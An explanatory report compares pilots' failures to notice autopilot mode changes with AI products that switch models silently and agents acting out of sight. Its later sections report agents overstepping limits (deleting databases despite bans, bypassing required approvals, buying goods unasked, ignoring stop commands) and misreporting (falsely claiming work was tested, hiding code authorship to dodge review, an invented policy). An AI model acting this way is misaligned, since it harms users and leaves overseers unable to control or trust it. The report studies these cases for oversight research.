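The Brazilian figure of two a year would mean four actual cases a year if pilots notice half of them, and 20 if they notice a tenth. The surveys contain no information about *p*. In the Brazilian survey, 81% of pilots had discovered the problem themselves, as had most of the Dutch pilots, but these figures leave out every case that nobody discovered.

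The same gap makes it hard to interpret the effect of experience. Among Brazilian pilots with more than 12,000 flying hours, 53% reported no mode confusion in the past year, compared with 12% of those with fewer than 4,000. The more experienced pilots may understand the automation better, but they may also check it less or forget minor surprises sooner, and either would produce the same answers. To estimate *p*, a researcher has to know when the mode changed and find out whether the pilot noticed.

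## What pilots notice and which announcements work: simulator experiments

In a simulator, researchers know exactly when the mode changed, so they can count the changes that pilots miss. Some also use eye trackers, which record where pilots look, to distinguish those who never looked at a mode label from those who looked at it and did nothing. But experimenters usually choose situations that they expect to cause trouble. If 16 of 20 pilots make a mistake in a simulator, it doesn't follow that 80% of crews make it in service, where the same situation may come up once in a career.

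### Routine tasks and unusual ones on the 737-300

After surveying 737-300 pilots, Sarter and Woods designed a simulated flight around the kinds of problem the pilots had described. Twenty airline pilots flew it individually, from Los Angeles to San Francisco, in about an hour. Fourteen already flew the aircraft for a living and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits. The other six were finishing their training on it. An instructor played both the second pilot and the air traffic controller, and an observer recorded what each pilot did. In quiet moments, the pilots also answered questions about what the automation would do.

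Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route, building a holding pattern or setting up an instrument approach. They did much worse when asked, just before take-off, how they would abandon the take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Below 64 knots, this autothrottle drives the thrust levers towards take-off power, so if a pilot pulls them back and lets go, they move forward again. At 64 knots it changes to a "throttle hold" mode, and the levers then stay where the pilot puts them. Sixteen pilots said they would pull the levers back, select reverse thrust and brake, but did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle.

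When the researchers asked directly about disconnecting it, three pilots realised they had left out a step. Two others weren't sure, and said they would hold the levers back by hand, just in case. One of the four who had answered correctly thought of disconnection as standard procedure and didn't know what would happen without it.

This result is weaker than it sounds because the pilots described the manoeuvre instead of flying it. In flight, a pilot with a hand still on the levers would feel them move forward. Sarter and Woods doubted that this would help, because a pilot who doesn't expect the levers to move has no reason to keep holding them.

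Other answers suggest a wider difficulty in predicting mode changes. Only five pilots expected both of the main autothrottle labels that appear during the take-off roll, and a pilot who doesn't know which label should appear will find it hard to notice a wrong one. Only five knew the height at which the go-around mode becomes available on an approach. When asked what happens if a pilot demands too steep a climb in vertical speed mode, 11 of the 20 could not say that the autopilot switches itself to level change. Pilots had reported this uncommanded change more often than any other in the survey.

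Experience helped with some mistakes more than others. Five of the six trainees entered new targets into the computer and then forgot to engage the mode that would use them, nine times in all. Only two of the 14 experienced pilots did this, once each, but five of the 14 could not predict the automatic switch out of vertical speed mode. Pilots can learn from forgetting to engage a mode because they see that the aircraft doesn't follow the new targets. But they may fly for years without demanding a climb steep enough to trigger the automatic switch.

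To simulate one failure, the experimenters cut off the signal from the glideslope, the radio beam that marks the correct descent path, when the aircraft was on final approach at about 3,000 ft. The glideslope indicator and the flight director bars vanished from the display, and the aircraft kept descending at the same rate. Some pilots took several minutes to realise what had happened, even though they were looking directly at the display. The researchers did not time them precisely. At 750 ft a minute, a normal rate of descent on an approach, an aircraft at 3,000 ft reaches the ground in four minutes. Sarter and Woods concluded that removing a symbol may be a poor way to signal that something is wrong.

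In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, Sarter and Woods (2000) report a later study in a full simulator of the Airbus A320, which had more autonomous automation than earlier airliners. Mode errors and automation surprises still occurred. There also seemed to be more opportunities for pilots to intervene late, or not at all, when the system did something undesirable. Sarter and Woods suggested that the aircraft's greater autonomy and the closer links between its systems might be the cause. The problem may therefore have changed from pressing the wrong button to failing to stop an unwanted action.

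### Pilots who looked at the label and did nothing

The 737 study could not show whether the pilots had looked at the mode labels. Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens used an eye tracker to find out. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes their experiment. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400, each made a simulated one-hour flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles with an experimenter in the other seat. The experimenters put a false label on the FMA three times, twice for the pitch mode and once for the autothrottle, to see whether the pilot would notice. They also put the automation into unsuitable modes.

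*Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* (Mumaw and Billman) reports that very few of the pilots who looked at the false or unsuitable information corrected it. A pilot's failure to act on a false label is hard to interpret. Pilots have little reason to suspect that the flight mode annunciator (FMA) is wrong, and ignoring a puzzling label may be sensible if the aircraft is flying as expected.

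A better test came in cruise, when the researchers arranged for the aircraft to be in VNAV ALT, a mode that holds the altitude and does not begin the descent at the planned point. The pilot had to get the aircraft back into VNAV PTH before then. Four of the 20 pilots did so. Of the other 16, nine had looked at the "VNAV ALT" label but did not change the mode. Many of those whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and could not explain why it had stayed level.

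If the four successful pilots also looked at the label, then 13 pilots looked at it and four of them (31%) acted correctly. A brighter label might have drawn the attention of the other seven, who apparently never looked, but at the same success rate only about two of them would have changed the mode. Most of the pilots needed to know what "VNAV ALT" would do at the start of the descent. A label such as "will not descend" might have given them that information without extra training, though the experiment did not test one.

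The researchers tested the pilots' knowledge of the VNAV modes after the flight and concluded that gaps in that knowledge and poor feedback from the displays contributed to the failures. They also found that pilots watched basic information such as speed and altitude far more than the mode labels. Pilots often failed to check even the modes they had just selected. Mumaw thought the layout encouraged this, because pilots select modes on one panel and have to confirm them on another display.

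Researchers can also misread eye-tracking data. Mumaw and Billman point out that a pilot's eyes may rest on a display while he or she listens to the radio or thinks about a holiday. Pilots can also notice movement at the edge of their vision, which an eye tracker won't record. And people can look straight at something unexpected without seeing it, which is called inattentional blindness. In a 1999 experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, viewers had to follow part of the action in a video, and almost half failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene.

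Mumaw and Billman therefore recommend combining eye tracking with other evidence. Researchers can briefly hide the display and ask the pilot what it showed, or encourage crews to talk about what they are noticing. The strongest evidence is the right action at the right time, since a pilot who changes VNAV ALT to VNAV PTH has probably seen and understood the label. Each method has drawbacks. Questions during the flight interrupt the work and may prompt pilots to watch more carefully, while questions after the flight test memory as well as what the pilot noticed.

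### What two pilots see together

An airliner has a second pilot who might notice a change that the first one misses. Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker (2006) tracked the eyes of two-pilot crews to see how they monitored and called out modes. Crews never visually checked almost 40% of the mode changes, according to Li, Horn and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot's Monitoring Performance*. They relied little on the FMA and kept track of the autopilot in other ways. Some of these missed checks were probably harmless, because a pilot who has just selected a mode may already know what the FMA will show. But a callout made without checking the FMA can't reveal that the system has done something else.

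If two pilots looked at the FMA independently of each other, each with the same chance *q* of missing a change, both would miss it with probability *q*². For both to miss 40% of changes, each would have to miss

*q* = √0.40 ≈ 0.63

or 63% of them. Real pilots are unlikely to be independent, since the same events draw both pairs of eyes. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, tracked the eyes of 17 current Boeing 737 crews and concluded that monitoring may seem inadequate because both pilots monitor in parallel. If they tend to look at the same instruments at the same moments, a second pilot adds less protection than the multiplication suggests. Dividing up the instruments, or agreeing who will watch the FMA during a change, could help more than telling both to look harder.

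### Repeating the Amsterdam failure

In *Analysis of Eye-Tracking Data During Conditions Conducive to Loss of Airplane State*, Dill, Young and colleagues examined what crews did in a situation like the one that led to the Turkish Airlines crash. In a 2016 NASA experiment, 11 airline crews flew more than 220 flights in a simulator that resembled a Boeing 787. In one of the 17 scenarios, a radio altimeter failed at about 1,600 ft on the approach. The autothrottle went to idle and the labels on the FMA changed to "IDLE" and "ROLLOUT FLARE". The only other indication of the fault was a small number giving the radio height.

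All the crews eventually disconnected the autopilot, the autothrottle or both, but several took 30 to 60 seconds. Eight of the 11 pilots flying looked at the FMA within five seconds of the failure. On five of the flights, the pilot monitoring took more than 18 seconds to look, although watching the automation was a large part of that pilot's job. In the crew that kept the aircraft steady, the pilot monitoring looked at the label after two seconds and studied it for 11 seconds. In some other crews, the pilots looked at or near the label but never mentioned the change. They asked what had just happened, or why the aircraft was behaving that way.

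At Amsterdam, between 84 and 98 seconds passed from the mode change to the stick shaker, so even a crew that took 60 seconds would have acted before the warning. But the comparison favours the simulator crews, because their aircraft pitched up and down as they fought the automation, which made it obvious that something was wrong. The Turkish aircraft stayed on its correct path while it slowed.

In the same experiment, the autothrottle disconnected while the crew were flying a holding pattern at about 230 knots. The displays indicated the disconnection, but the researchers suppressed the usual warning tone. The aircraft kept to its path and gradually lost speed until someone intervened. The table shows the five flights and counts only looks at the airspeed indicator that lasted longer than a second.

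| Flight | Time before the speed began to recover | Speed lost | Looks at airspeed by both pilots | Average time between looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118 s | 84 knots | 16 | 7 s |
| 2 | 22 s | 9 knots | 5 | 4 s |
| 3 | 50 s | 22 knots | 8 | 6 s |
| 4 | 108 s | 40 knots | 11 | 10 s |
| 5 | 79 s | 25 knots | 11 | 7 s |

On the first flight, the two pilots between them looked at the airspeed about once every seven seconds for almost two minutes while it fell by 84 knots. The monitoring pilot finally said "watch your airspeed", and the stick shaker came on briefly as the other pilot began to recover. Complacency, if it means failing to look, can't explain this. The pilots may have been reading the airspeed without comparing it with the speed they wanted, because they were busy with the hold and assumed that the autothrottle was maintaining that speed.

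Dill and colleagues noted that looking more often did not necessarily lead to a faster recovery. The crew that recovered first did look most often, but this is partly a result of the counting method, because the look that reveals the problem raises the average rate more in a short episode than in a long one. The experiment also had no comparison with the tone switched on, so it can't show how much time the tone would have saved.

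### Green borders and a different place for the labels

The FMA sits above the information that pilots watch most. Li, Horn and colleagues tried to connect the two by drawing a green border around the airspeed, altitude or heading whenever the automation was controlling it. On a conventional Boeing 777 display, a pilot checking whether the automation is controlling speed must first read the autothrottle label. Some labels, including "HOLD", mean that the autothrottle is engaged but is not holding a speed. In that case, the pilot must also check whether the pitch mode is controlling speed and whether the autopilot is on. With the new display, the pilot would only need to look for a border around the airspeed.

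The researchers recorded an approach to Gatwick in a desktop flight simulator and made a second version with the borders added. Twenty people with 40 to 11,000 hours of flying experience watched both versions, so some had far less experience than an airline pilot. They had to call out every change on the FMA, every 10-knot change in speed and every 100 ft change in altitude.

Six labels changed during the approach. Participants called out an average of 4.8 mode changes with the borders and 3.5 without, or 80% and 58% if each change counted once. With the borders, the average look shortened from 0.46 to 0.39 seconds, and participants rated the task as less mentally demanding. The borders made no statistically significant difference to the size of participants' eye movements, to physical demand or to frustration.

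These results support using the borders to make changes more visible, but the test favoured them. The participants knew they had to look for mode changes, whereas pilots on a normal flight usually have no such instruction. The extra tasks also kept the participants' eyes on airspeed and altitude, where the borders appeared. Pilots do watch those areas on real flights, which was the reason for the design, but they also have to fly the aircraft and talk to controllers, and the participants did neither while watching the recording.

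Participants also only had to report that the text had changed, not explain what the new mode would do, so the experiment provides little evidence about the problem that nine of the Boeing 747 pilots had. In *The integrated mode management interface*, Hutchins defines mode management more broadly, to include understanding the consequences of a mode and anticipating automatic changes. A test of a new display should measure these as well. For example, researchers could stop the simulation after a change and ask pilots whether the aircraft will level off.

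On the San Francisco flight, the border around the airspeed would have disappeared when the autothrottle went into HOLD. That would have been easier to interpret than "HOLD", but the pilots would still have had to notice that something was missing, and some of the 737 pilots took minutes to notice a missing glideslope indicator. A red or amber border for a speed that nothing is controlling might be easier to notice. But it would also appear whenever a pilot deliberately controlled the speed by hand, so the designer would have to decide when to show it.

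Another approach is to move the labels. Li, White and colleagues (2016), in *The evaluation of pilot's situational awareness during mode changes*, tested this in a Boeing 747 simulator. They compared the labels' normal position with one at the top of the instrument panel, beside the mode control panel where pilots select modes. The 19 participants, who included professional pilots, private pilots and aerospace engineers, looked at the labels for less time on average in the new position. Their pupils were also smaller, which the researchers took as a sign of lower workload.

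Both measures are indirect. A short look may mean that the label was easy to read or that the person thought about it only briefly. The researchers called their sample small and treated the results as a reason for further research. Moving the labels next to the buttons should mainly help pilots check the modes they select. An indirect mode change can occur when the pilot has no reason to look at the panel, so the new position would help only if it drew the pilot's attention.

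### Signals that don't depend on looking at the label

A vibration can also reach a pilot who is looking somewhere else. Sklar and Sarter (1999) tested wrist vibrations that signalled unexpected mode changes. Pilots who received the vibrations detected more changes and responded faster than those who had only the usual visual labels. The vibrations did not interfere with the visual tasks the pilots were doing at the same time.

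Nikolic and Sarter (2001) obtained a similar result with two visual displays designed for peripheral vision, the area outside the centre of gaze. Both improved detection and response time over the current labels, without disrupting other visual work any more than those labels did. Peripheral vision is good at detecting movement and large changes in brightness or colour but poor at reading, so a small text label makes little use of it.

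These experiments give better support for changing the signal than for telling pilots to monitor harder, because the pilots noticed more while doing the same work. But a vibration or a flash can indicate only that a mode has changed, and perhaps which of a few kinds of mode it was, so the pilot still has to look at the label and know what it means. An experiment lasting an hour or two also can't show how pilots would respond to the same vibration after feeling it thousands of times.

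Training may be the only quick way to help pilots who see a label but don't understand it. Mumaw said in 2000 that pilots tended to learn a limited set of procedures without a framework for predicting what the system would do. Boeing was preparing material on the 757 and 767 that would explain why each mode existed, when to use it and which labels to expect, emphasising the vertical path. Mumaw also wanted better displays, but he expected them to take longer to introduce than improved training.

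### The cost of announcing every change

If pilots miss changes, one might simply add a sound to all of them. The difficulty is that most mode changes are expected and harmless. Suppose that an airliner makes *n* mode changes on an average flight and that a pilot makes *F* flights a year. If *s* of the changes in a year would mislead the pilot without an alert, the share of alerts that matter is

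*s* ÷ (*n* × *F*)

The pilots in the Dutch survey made about 336 flights a year and had about three surprises. Assume, for illustration, that there are 30 mode changes on each flight, and that all three surprises came from a mode change. Then the share is

3 ÷ (30 × 336) = 3 ÷ 10,080

or one alert in 3,360. Fewer than a tenth of the surprises led to an undesired speed, altitude or other aircraft state, so at most about one alert in 33,600 would prevent such an event.

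The survey could not count confusions that pilots never noticed. If they notice only a tenth of them, there are really 30 a year.

An alternative is to announce only the changes that pilots neither selected nor set up in advance. Suppose each flight has two such changes, and they cause two of the three surprises.

| What sets off the alert | Alerts a year | Alerts that matter | Share that matter |
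|---|---|---|---|
| Every mode change | 10,080 | 3 | 1 in 3,360 |
| Every mode change, if pilots notice only a tenth of their confusions | 10,080 | 30 | 1 in 336 |
| Only changes that pilots did not select or set up | 672 | 2 | 1 in 336 |

In this example, selective alerting makes each alert ten times more likely to matter, but one surprise a year now goes unannounced, and it might be an important one. At San Francisco, the pilot caused the change to HOLD by pulling the thrust levers back, so a system that didn't announce changes caused by the pilot's own actions might not have announced that one. A better rule would compare the new mode with what the pilot was probably trying to do, but the system would have to infer the pilot's intention and could get it wrong.

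The unnecessary alerts would also come at bad times. Mode changes are frequent during departures and approaches, when pilots are already talking to controllers and changing the aircraft's configuration. Woods and Sarter include "Stop interrupting me while I am busy" in their list of pilots' complaints about automation. Li, Horn and colleagues cite Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider (2009), who found that continuous sounds kept operators informed about one task but interfered with others. Li, Horn and colleagues also warned that their own green borders might distract pilots or make less prominent information harder to see.

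Pilots may eventually stop responding to an alert that is nearly always irrelevant, so it no longer helps on the rare occasion when it matters. The French investigators of the Strasbourg crash worried about this with ground proximity alarms, which could sound falsely on that approach. None of the display tests lasted long enough to measure this effect. A fair test would have to give pilots months of ordinary flights with the new alert, then introduce an unexpected mode change.

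### Signals that grow stronger

Woods and Sarter preferred graded signals to single-threshold alarms. Graded signals would interrupt pilots less, because they can begin faintly, while the evidence of trouble is weak, and pilots can glance at them when convenient.

On the China Airlines 747, an alarm set to sound once the autopilot had turned the control wheel 7 degrees would have given the captain the most time, but it would probably also sound often in turbulence. A graded display could show a short bar at 7 degrees, lengthen and colour it as the wheel turned further, and add a sound near 20 degrees. The F-16's chevrons work similarly.

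A mode change is harder to grade, because the mode is either active or it isn't, but the difference between the aircraft's behaviour and the crew's target can grow. In the NASA holding patterns, if the speed fell steadily, a signal that began when the aircraft was 10 knots too slow would have come 14 to 32 seconds after the autothrottle disconnected on four of the five flights. Those crews took 50 to 118 seconds to begin recovering. The fifth crew recovered before losing 10 knots.

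This kind of signal would not have helped as much at Amsterdam. The Turkish aircraft was faster than its selected speed until 24 seconds before the stick shaker, so a signal based on low speed could not have started sooner. An earlier signal would have had to compare the mode with the situation, for example by detecting that a landing mode had engaged while the aircraft was still nearly 2,000 ft up. Designers therefore need to grade a signal by the expected consequences of a mode as well as by the deviation that has already happened.

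Woods and Sarter had good evidence that single thresholds can fail, but it did not come from a direct comparison of graded and ungraded alerts. A signal that strengthens very gradually could also escape notice, as the falling airspeed did on the climb out of Adelaide. The steps in a graded alert have to be large enough for a pilot to tell one from the next.

### What the rules require

Regulators require systems to announce their modes, though mostly visually. Section 25.1329 of the FAA's airworthiness standards, amended in 2006, requires flight guidance systems on large aircraft to indicate the current mode, including armed modes, transitions and reversions. A reversion is an automatic change to another mode when the system can't or shouldn't continue in the one selected. The position of a switch does not count as an indication, because a switch can stay in place after the system has changed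 mode.

Each pilot must be able to see the indications in all expected lighting, and the overall design must minimise errors and confusion about how the system behaves. Li, Horn and colleagues note that European rules also require the display of the current mode and a design that minimises crew errors. In its guidance, the FAA suggests making the change from an armed to an active mode briefly more noticeable, for instance with a box around the label for ten seconds.

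The FAA rule is stricter about disconnections than about mode changes. Each pilot must receive a visual and audible warning distinct from all others when the autopilot disconnects, and a caution, which is a less urgent alert, when the autothrottle disconnects. A change to a mode such as HOLD needs an indication but not necessarily a caution, because the autothrottle is still engaged. But if a pilot is relying on the autothrottle to maintain speed, the change to HOLD can be as dangerous as a disconnection.

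Another FAA rule, section 25.1302, applies to cockpit equipment more generally and requires its behaviour to be "predictable and unambiguous" where that matters to the crew's tasks. This goes further than requiring a label, since it covers accurately labelled designs whose behaviour pilots can't foresee. Neither rule specifies what proportion of pilots must notice a mode change, or how quickly.

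## AI systems that change what they do without saying so

Users of ChatGPT and Claude can choose from a menu which AI model answers them. This is a mode selection, because the models differ in ability and in what they refuse to do. But the company's software may also send a message to a different model automatically, usually because a check has flagged the content. For the user this is an indirect mode change, and the companies have announced it in very different ways.

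### ChatGPT's safety router

In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025), OpenAI said that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. ChatGPT would do this whichever model the user had selected because, according to OpenAI, reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently. OpenAI did not mention a notice in the chat to tell users about the switch.

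Later that month, paying users complained that ChatGPT was secretly switching models. In a statement that the blogger Willison (2025) reproduced, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said OpenAI was testing a router that temporarily switched models for single messages when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". This trigger is much wider than acute distress. Turley said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked". The Decoder reported that users were not notified of a switch, and TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that they could not turn the switching off.

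OpenAI's statements confirm that it overrode users' choice of model. It is less certain how often the router redirected harmless messages. The Decoder described one user's analysis in which ordinary emotional or personal prompts often went to a stricter model, and other users reported similar results. But these users were looking for switches, so their tests can't be used to estimate how often this happens in normal conversations.

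Telling users about a change of model only when they ask is weak annunciation, because they have to suspect the change first. The router also handled each message separately, so a user's question could go to a different model from the message that prompted it. One subscriber quoted by TechRadar called the model menu "UI theater", which implies that the menu went on showing the user's own choice. If so, it was no better than the position of a cockpit switch, which the FAA does not accept as an indication of the mode.

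OpenAI did provide notices for a similar system in early 2026, but it began rerouting requests before every version of the product could display them. If automated checks found signs of suspicious cyber activity, they sent requests for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the responding model's name appeared in request logs, and a test version of the command-line tool displayed a notice. Other versions would get the notice "in the next few days". OpenAI acknowledged that the checks sometimes flagged legitimate work. A programmer without the notice might have seen only worse code, which has many other possible causes. OpenAI has since withdrawn both models from Codex for ChatGPT subscribers, according to a forum thread titled *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions*.

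### A weaker answer from the same model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a safeguard that could weaken an answer without visibly switching models. It applied to requests about developing the most advanced language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the original description from the system card, the safety document published with the model. According to this description, the safeguard could alter the prompt, adjust the model's internal activity or apply a small amount of extra training, all without the user seeing it.

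Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. So small an average could still mean a large effect on those organisations. If *f* is the share of all requests that the safeguard weakened, and *g* is the share of all requests that came from the affected organisations, then the proportion of their requests that it weakened is

*f* ÷ *g*

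If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations used Fable 5 as much as the average customer, 0.03 ÷ 0.1, or 30%, of their requests would have been affected. If they used it ten times as much, the figure would be 3%.

Anthropic disclosed the capability limits on Claude Fable 5 in one paragraph of a 319-page document. Critics told users about them within hours, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. They objected that a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user that it won't. Goldman also recalled earlier complaints from developers that Anthropic had quietly changed its coding tool, Claude Code, and made it worse.

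Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the release. In statements quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company said that a visible safeguard takes time to make robust because people can probe it. It said an invisible one could be narrower, which let it release the model quickly with few false positives. Anthropic now called this choice "the wrong tradeoff". The reasoning had some merit, because a notice also tells a determined violator which requests to rephrase. But a researcher whose legitimate request was wrongly flagged would have received a poor answer with no reason to appeal, and might have concluded that the idea itself was poor.

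The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the replacement on 11 June. Flagged requests would now go to an Opus model, as Fable 5's flagged cybersecurity requests already did.

### How Claude announces a fallback

Claude's apps now announce these switches, which Anthropic calls fallbacks. Two Anthropic help pages, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, describe nearly the same sequence. Automated checks examine everything the model reads, including files and search results, so content the user never typed can trigger a fallback. Claude then reruns the request on a less capable model, displays a notice and labels the answer with that model's name. The menu also switches to that model and stays there until the user changes it back. If users turn off automatic switching, the conversation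 pauses and they decide what to do.

This informs users of the switch much better than telling them only when they ask. A user who misses the notice can still see the label or the menu. But if they miss those too, or forget to switch back, they will stay on the weaker model for the rest of the conversation, much as the crew climbing out of Adelaide stayed in level change. The design looks sound, but there is no evidence of how well it works, because the help pages contain no figures on how many users notice a switch.

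The arrangement differs for software that connects to Claude through Anthropic's programming interface. Developers have to set up fallbacks to a second model themselves; otherwise, a blocked request returns a code giving the reason it stopped. When a fallback is used, the second model's answer arrives with an annotation, according to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*. Whether users learn of the switch depends on what the developer does with that annotation.

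Even an explicit refusal can go unnoticed. Inspect, a tool for testing AI models from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), treats a refusal as an ordinary answer by default. The refusal typically scores zero, the same as a failed attempt, so a tester who looks only at the scores could mistake a model that refused a task for one that couldn't do it. Inspect has a setting that stops the test with an error when a model refuses, but the tester has to turn it on.

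### Incidents involving agents

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. It can therefore depart from an instruction by taking an action that the user may not see until it is finished. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classified 695 publicly reported incidents, the broadest collection of such cases described here.

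They started with 3,754 records from two public databases of AI incidents. They searched these by product name, tag and words in the title, removed duplicates, and read the source reports for the remaining 950. They kept an incident only if a deployed agent had caused a real failure in its dealings with people. Two researchers then developed 12 categories from the incidents themselves, over more than sixteen rounds of revision. An incident could belong to several categories. The two researchers agreed well when they independently coded a fifth of the incidents.

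"Agent" here has a broad meaning that includes chatbots. In 453 of the incidents, the user took part in each step, and in the other 242 the agent worked largely on its own. These categories have the most to do with hidden actions and failed attempts to take over:

| Category | What went wrong | All incidents | Agent largely on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary violation | The agent did more, or reached further, than the user thought they had delegated | 261 | 91 |
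| Failure goes undetected | Nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or people | 152 | 38 |
| No timely intervention | The failure was visible, but too late for anyone to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | Someone tried to stop the agent or take over, and did not regain control | 42 | 17 |
| Limited visibility | The user couldn't tell what the agent was doing, had done or would do next | 38 | 19 |

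These numbers don't measure how common each problem is, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because the databases contain only incidents that people noticed and publicised. News reports describe the damage more reliably than what was on the user's screen, so limited visibility may be more common than the 38 cases suggest. The search also missed relevant incidents. In a random sample of 280 records it had excluded, 23 qualified. At that rate, about 228 of the 2,775 excluded records were relevant, or roughly a quarter of all the relevant incidents in the databases. None of the 23 needed a new category, which suggests that the set of categories is more complete than the count of incidents.

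A director at Meta watched an agent start deleting her email and repeatedly told it to stop, with no effect. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program there, it had deleted more than 200 messages. The handoff failed even though she could see what the agent was doing. In Christoffersen and Woods's terms, she had observability but not directability. In another incident, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. Announcing the deletion as it began would have been almost useless, because no one could have acted in time.

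### Who made the change, and what the user learned

Sorting the incidents by who departed from the instruction and why makes them easier to compare with the aviation cases. In one of the clearest examples of an agent apparently acting for the user's benefit, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. The purchase served his apparent goal, but he had asked only for information and had no chance to object beforehand.

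Other incidents look similar but are not the same kind of case. While Claude Cowork was cleaning up a user's desktop, a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared. The user could not see which files it was removing, but the loss looks like a mistake in carrying out the task, not a decision to do something better. Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's production database despite an explicit ban on changes. Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, used an engineer's inherited access to bypass a rule that two people must approve changes, and took a cloud service offline for about 13 hours. Both agents broke a rule while doing an assigned task, so neither case is evidence about well-intended departures. The Kiro case also shows that requiring two people to act, the safeguard that might have prevented the confusion over steering on the USS John S. McCain, fails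 if the machine can use the authority of one of them.

Some agents gave false reports. Anthropic's system card lists shortcomings of Claude Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5's underlying model that it offers to selected partners. In one example, the model said it had tested its work from end to end when it had not. In another, it also broke the rules by trying to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. These individual examples show that false reports occur, but not how often. A false report can also come from a system other than the one that misbehaved. When customers of the coding company Cursor asked about a login bug, its AI support agent told them the behaviour was company policy, although no such policy existed.

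| Case | Who made the change, and why | What the user learned |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's router, September 2025 | The provider, to handle sensitive conversations more safely | No report unless the user asked |
| Codex rerouting, early 2026 | The provider, to prevent cyber misuse | No report in some versions at first |
| Fable 5's original safeguard | The provider, to avoid speeding up other AI developers | Buried report |
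| Claude's current fallbacks | The provider, mainly to prevent misuse | A notice and a label each time |
| Operator's eggs | The agent, apparently for the user's benefit | No report before the purchase |
| Claude Cowork's photographs | The agent, apparently by mistake | No report of which files it was removing |
| Replit's database | The agent, against an explicit ban | A report only after the deletion |
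| Kiro's outage | The agent, bypassing a required approval | No request for the second approval |
| Mythos 5's untested work | The agent, for unclear reasons | False report |
| Cursor's login bug | A software fault | False explanation from the support agent |

Most of the evidence about well-intended changes comes from those made by providers. OpenAI rerouted distressed users for their own sake, while the coding and model-development safeguards were meant to protect other people from what users might do. The Operator agent's purchase, which cost the journalist $31, is a single case of a well-intended change by an agent.

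### How developers oversee agents

A report helps only if someone reads it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervised coding agents. Nearly all of the developers used agents for work several times a week.

The developers put most of their effort into setting up the agent's work and reviewing the result. Before it ran, they restricted what it could do, agreed a plan with it and broke the work into small pieces. They rarely watched it work, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning, though they skimmed when they did look. One developer had noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour an agent "starts doing random things", including things the developer had not asked for.

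Several developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done. One said they looked at the plan and the final result and didn't care what happened in between. They were like a pilot who selects a mode and assumes it is still active. If the agent abandons the plan halfway, the plan on the screen looks the same. The developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, but an agent can pass every test and still have changed something that no test covers.

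Not everyone worked this way. One developer read and approved every line of code for serious projects, because colleagues relied on the developer to know how it worked. Others checked existing products carefully but let agents run freely on prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts not as laziness but as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read.

The study can't show how many departures developers miss because of these habits. The developers described their own behaviour, and nobody checked their accounts against recordings of their work. Twelve of the 17 worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers also gave agents fairly small tasks, which needed less watching. Agents have since taken on longer tasks, and developers may now watch them more closely, or may have even more to skim.

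### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem gets worse with use. They start from Bainbridge's irony of automation. As an agent takes over more of the work, its supervisor practises less and gradually loses the skill needed to judge the result. Most requests for approval are routine, so the supervisor gets used to approving them quickly. When something unusual happens, the supervisor has to switch to careful analysis, which people find hard in the middle of a task. Mitchell and colleagues add that careless approvals may be reinforced if developers use them to train later systems.

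They want developers to build in pauses and displays that help supervisors regain their understanding of what is happening. They also want employers to rotate supervisors and help them maintain their skills.

This position paper draws on other people's research and reports no new experiment. Some of that research concerns different activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot. For coding agents, it relies partly on interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues. Passi is an author of both papers, so they don't independently support the same conclusion. The interviews took place only once, so they can't show a decline in developers' ability to review code. A developer who skims may have lost the ability to review code closely, or may be saving it for work that matters. A study could distinguish these possibilities by having the same developers review code with planted errors, without an agent,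 at intervals over a year.

### An experiment on agents' reports

None of these studies tested whether a report from an agent helps its user catch a departure. Wang and colleagues note that safety benchmarks for agents don't test this either, because they keep the user's role fixed and score only the model's behaviour. The simulator studies, in which researchers changed the signal and counted what pilots noticed, therefore provide more direct evidence than anything described here about AI agents.

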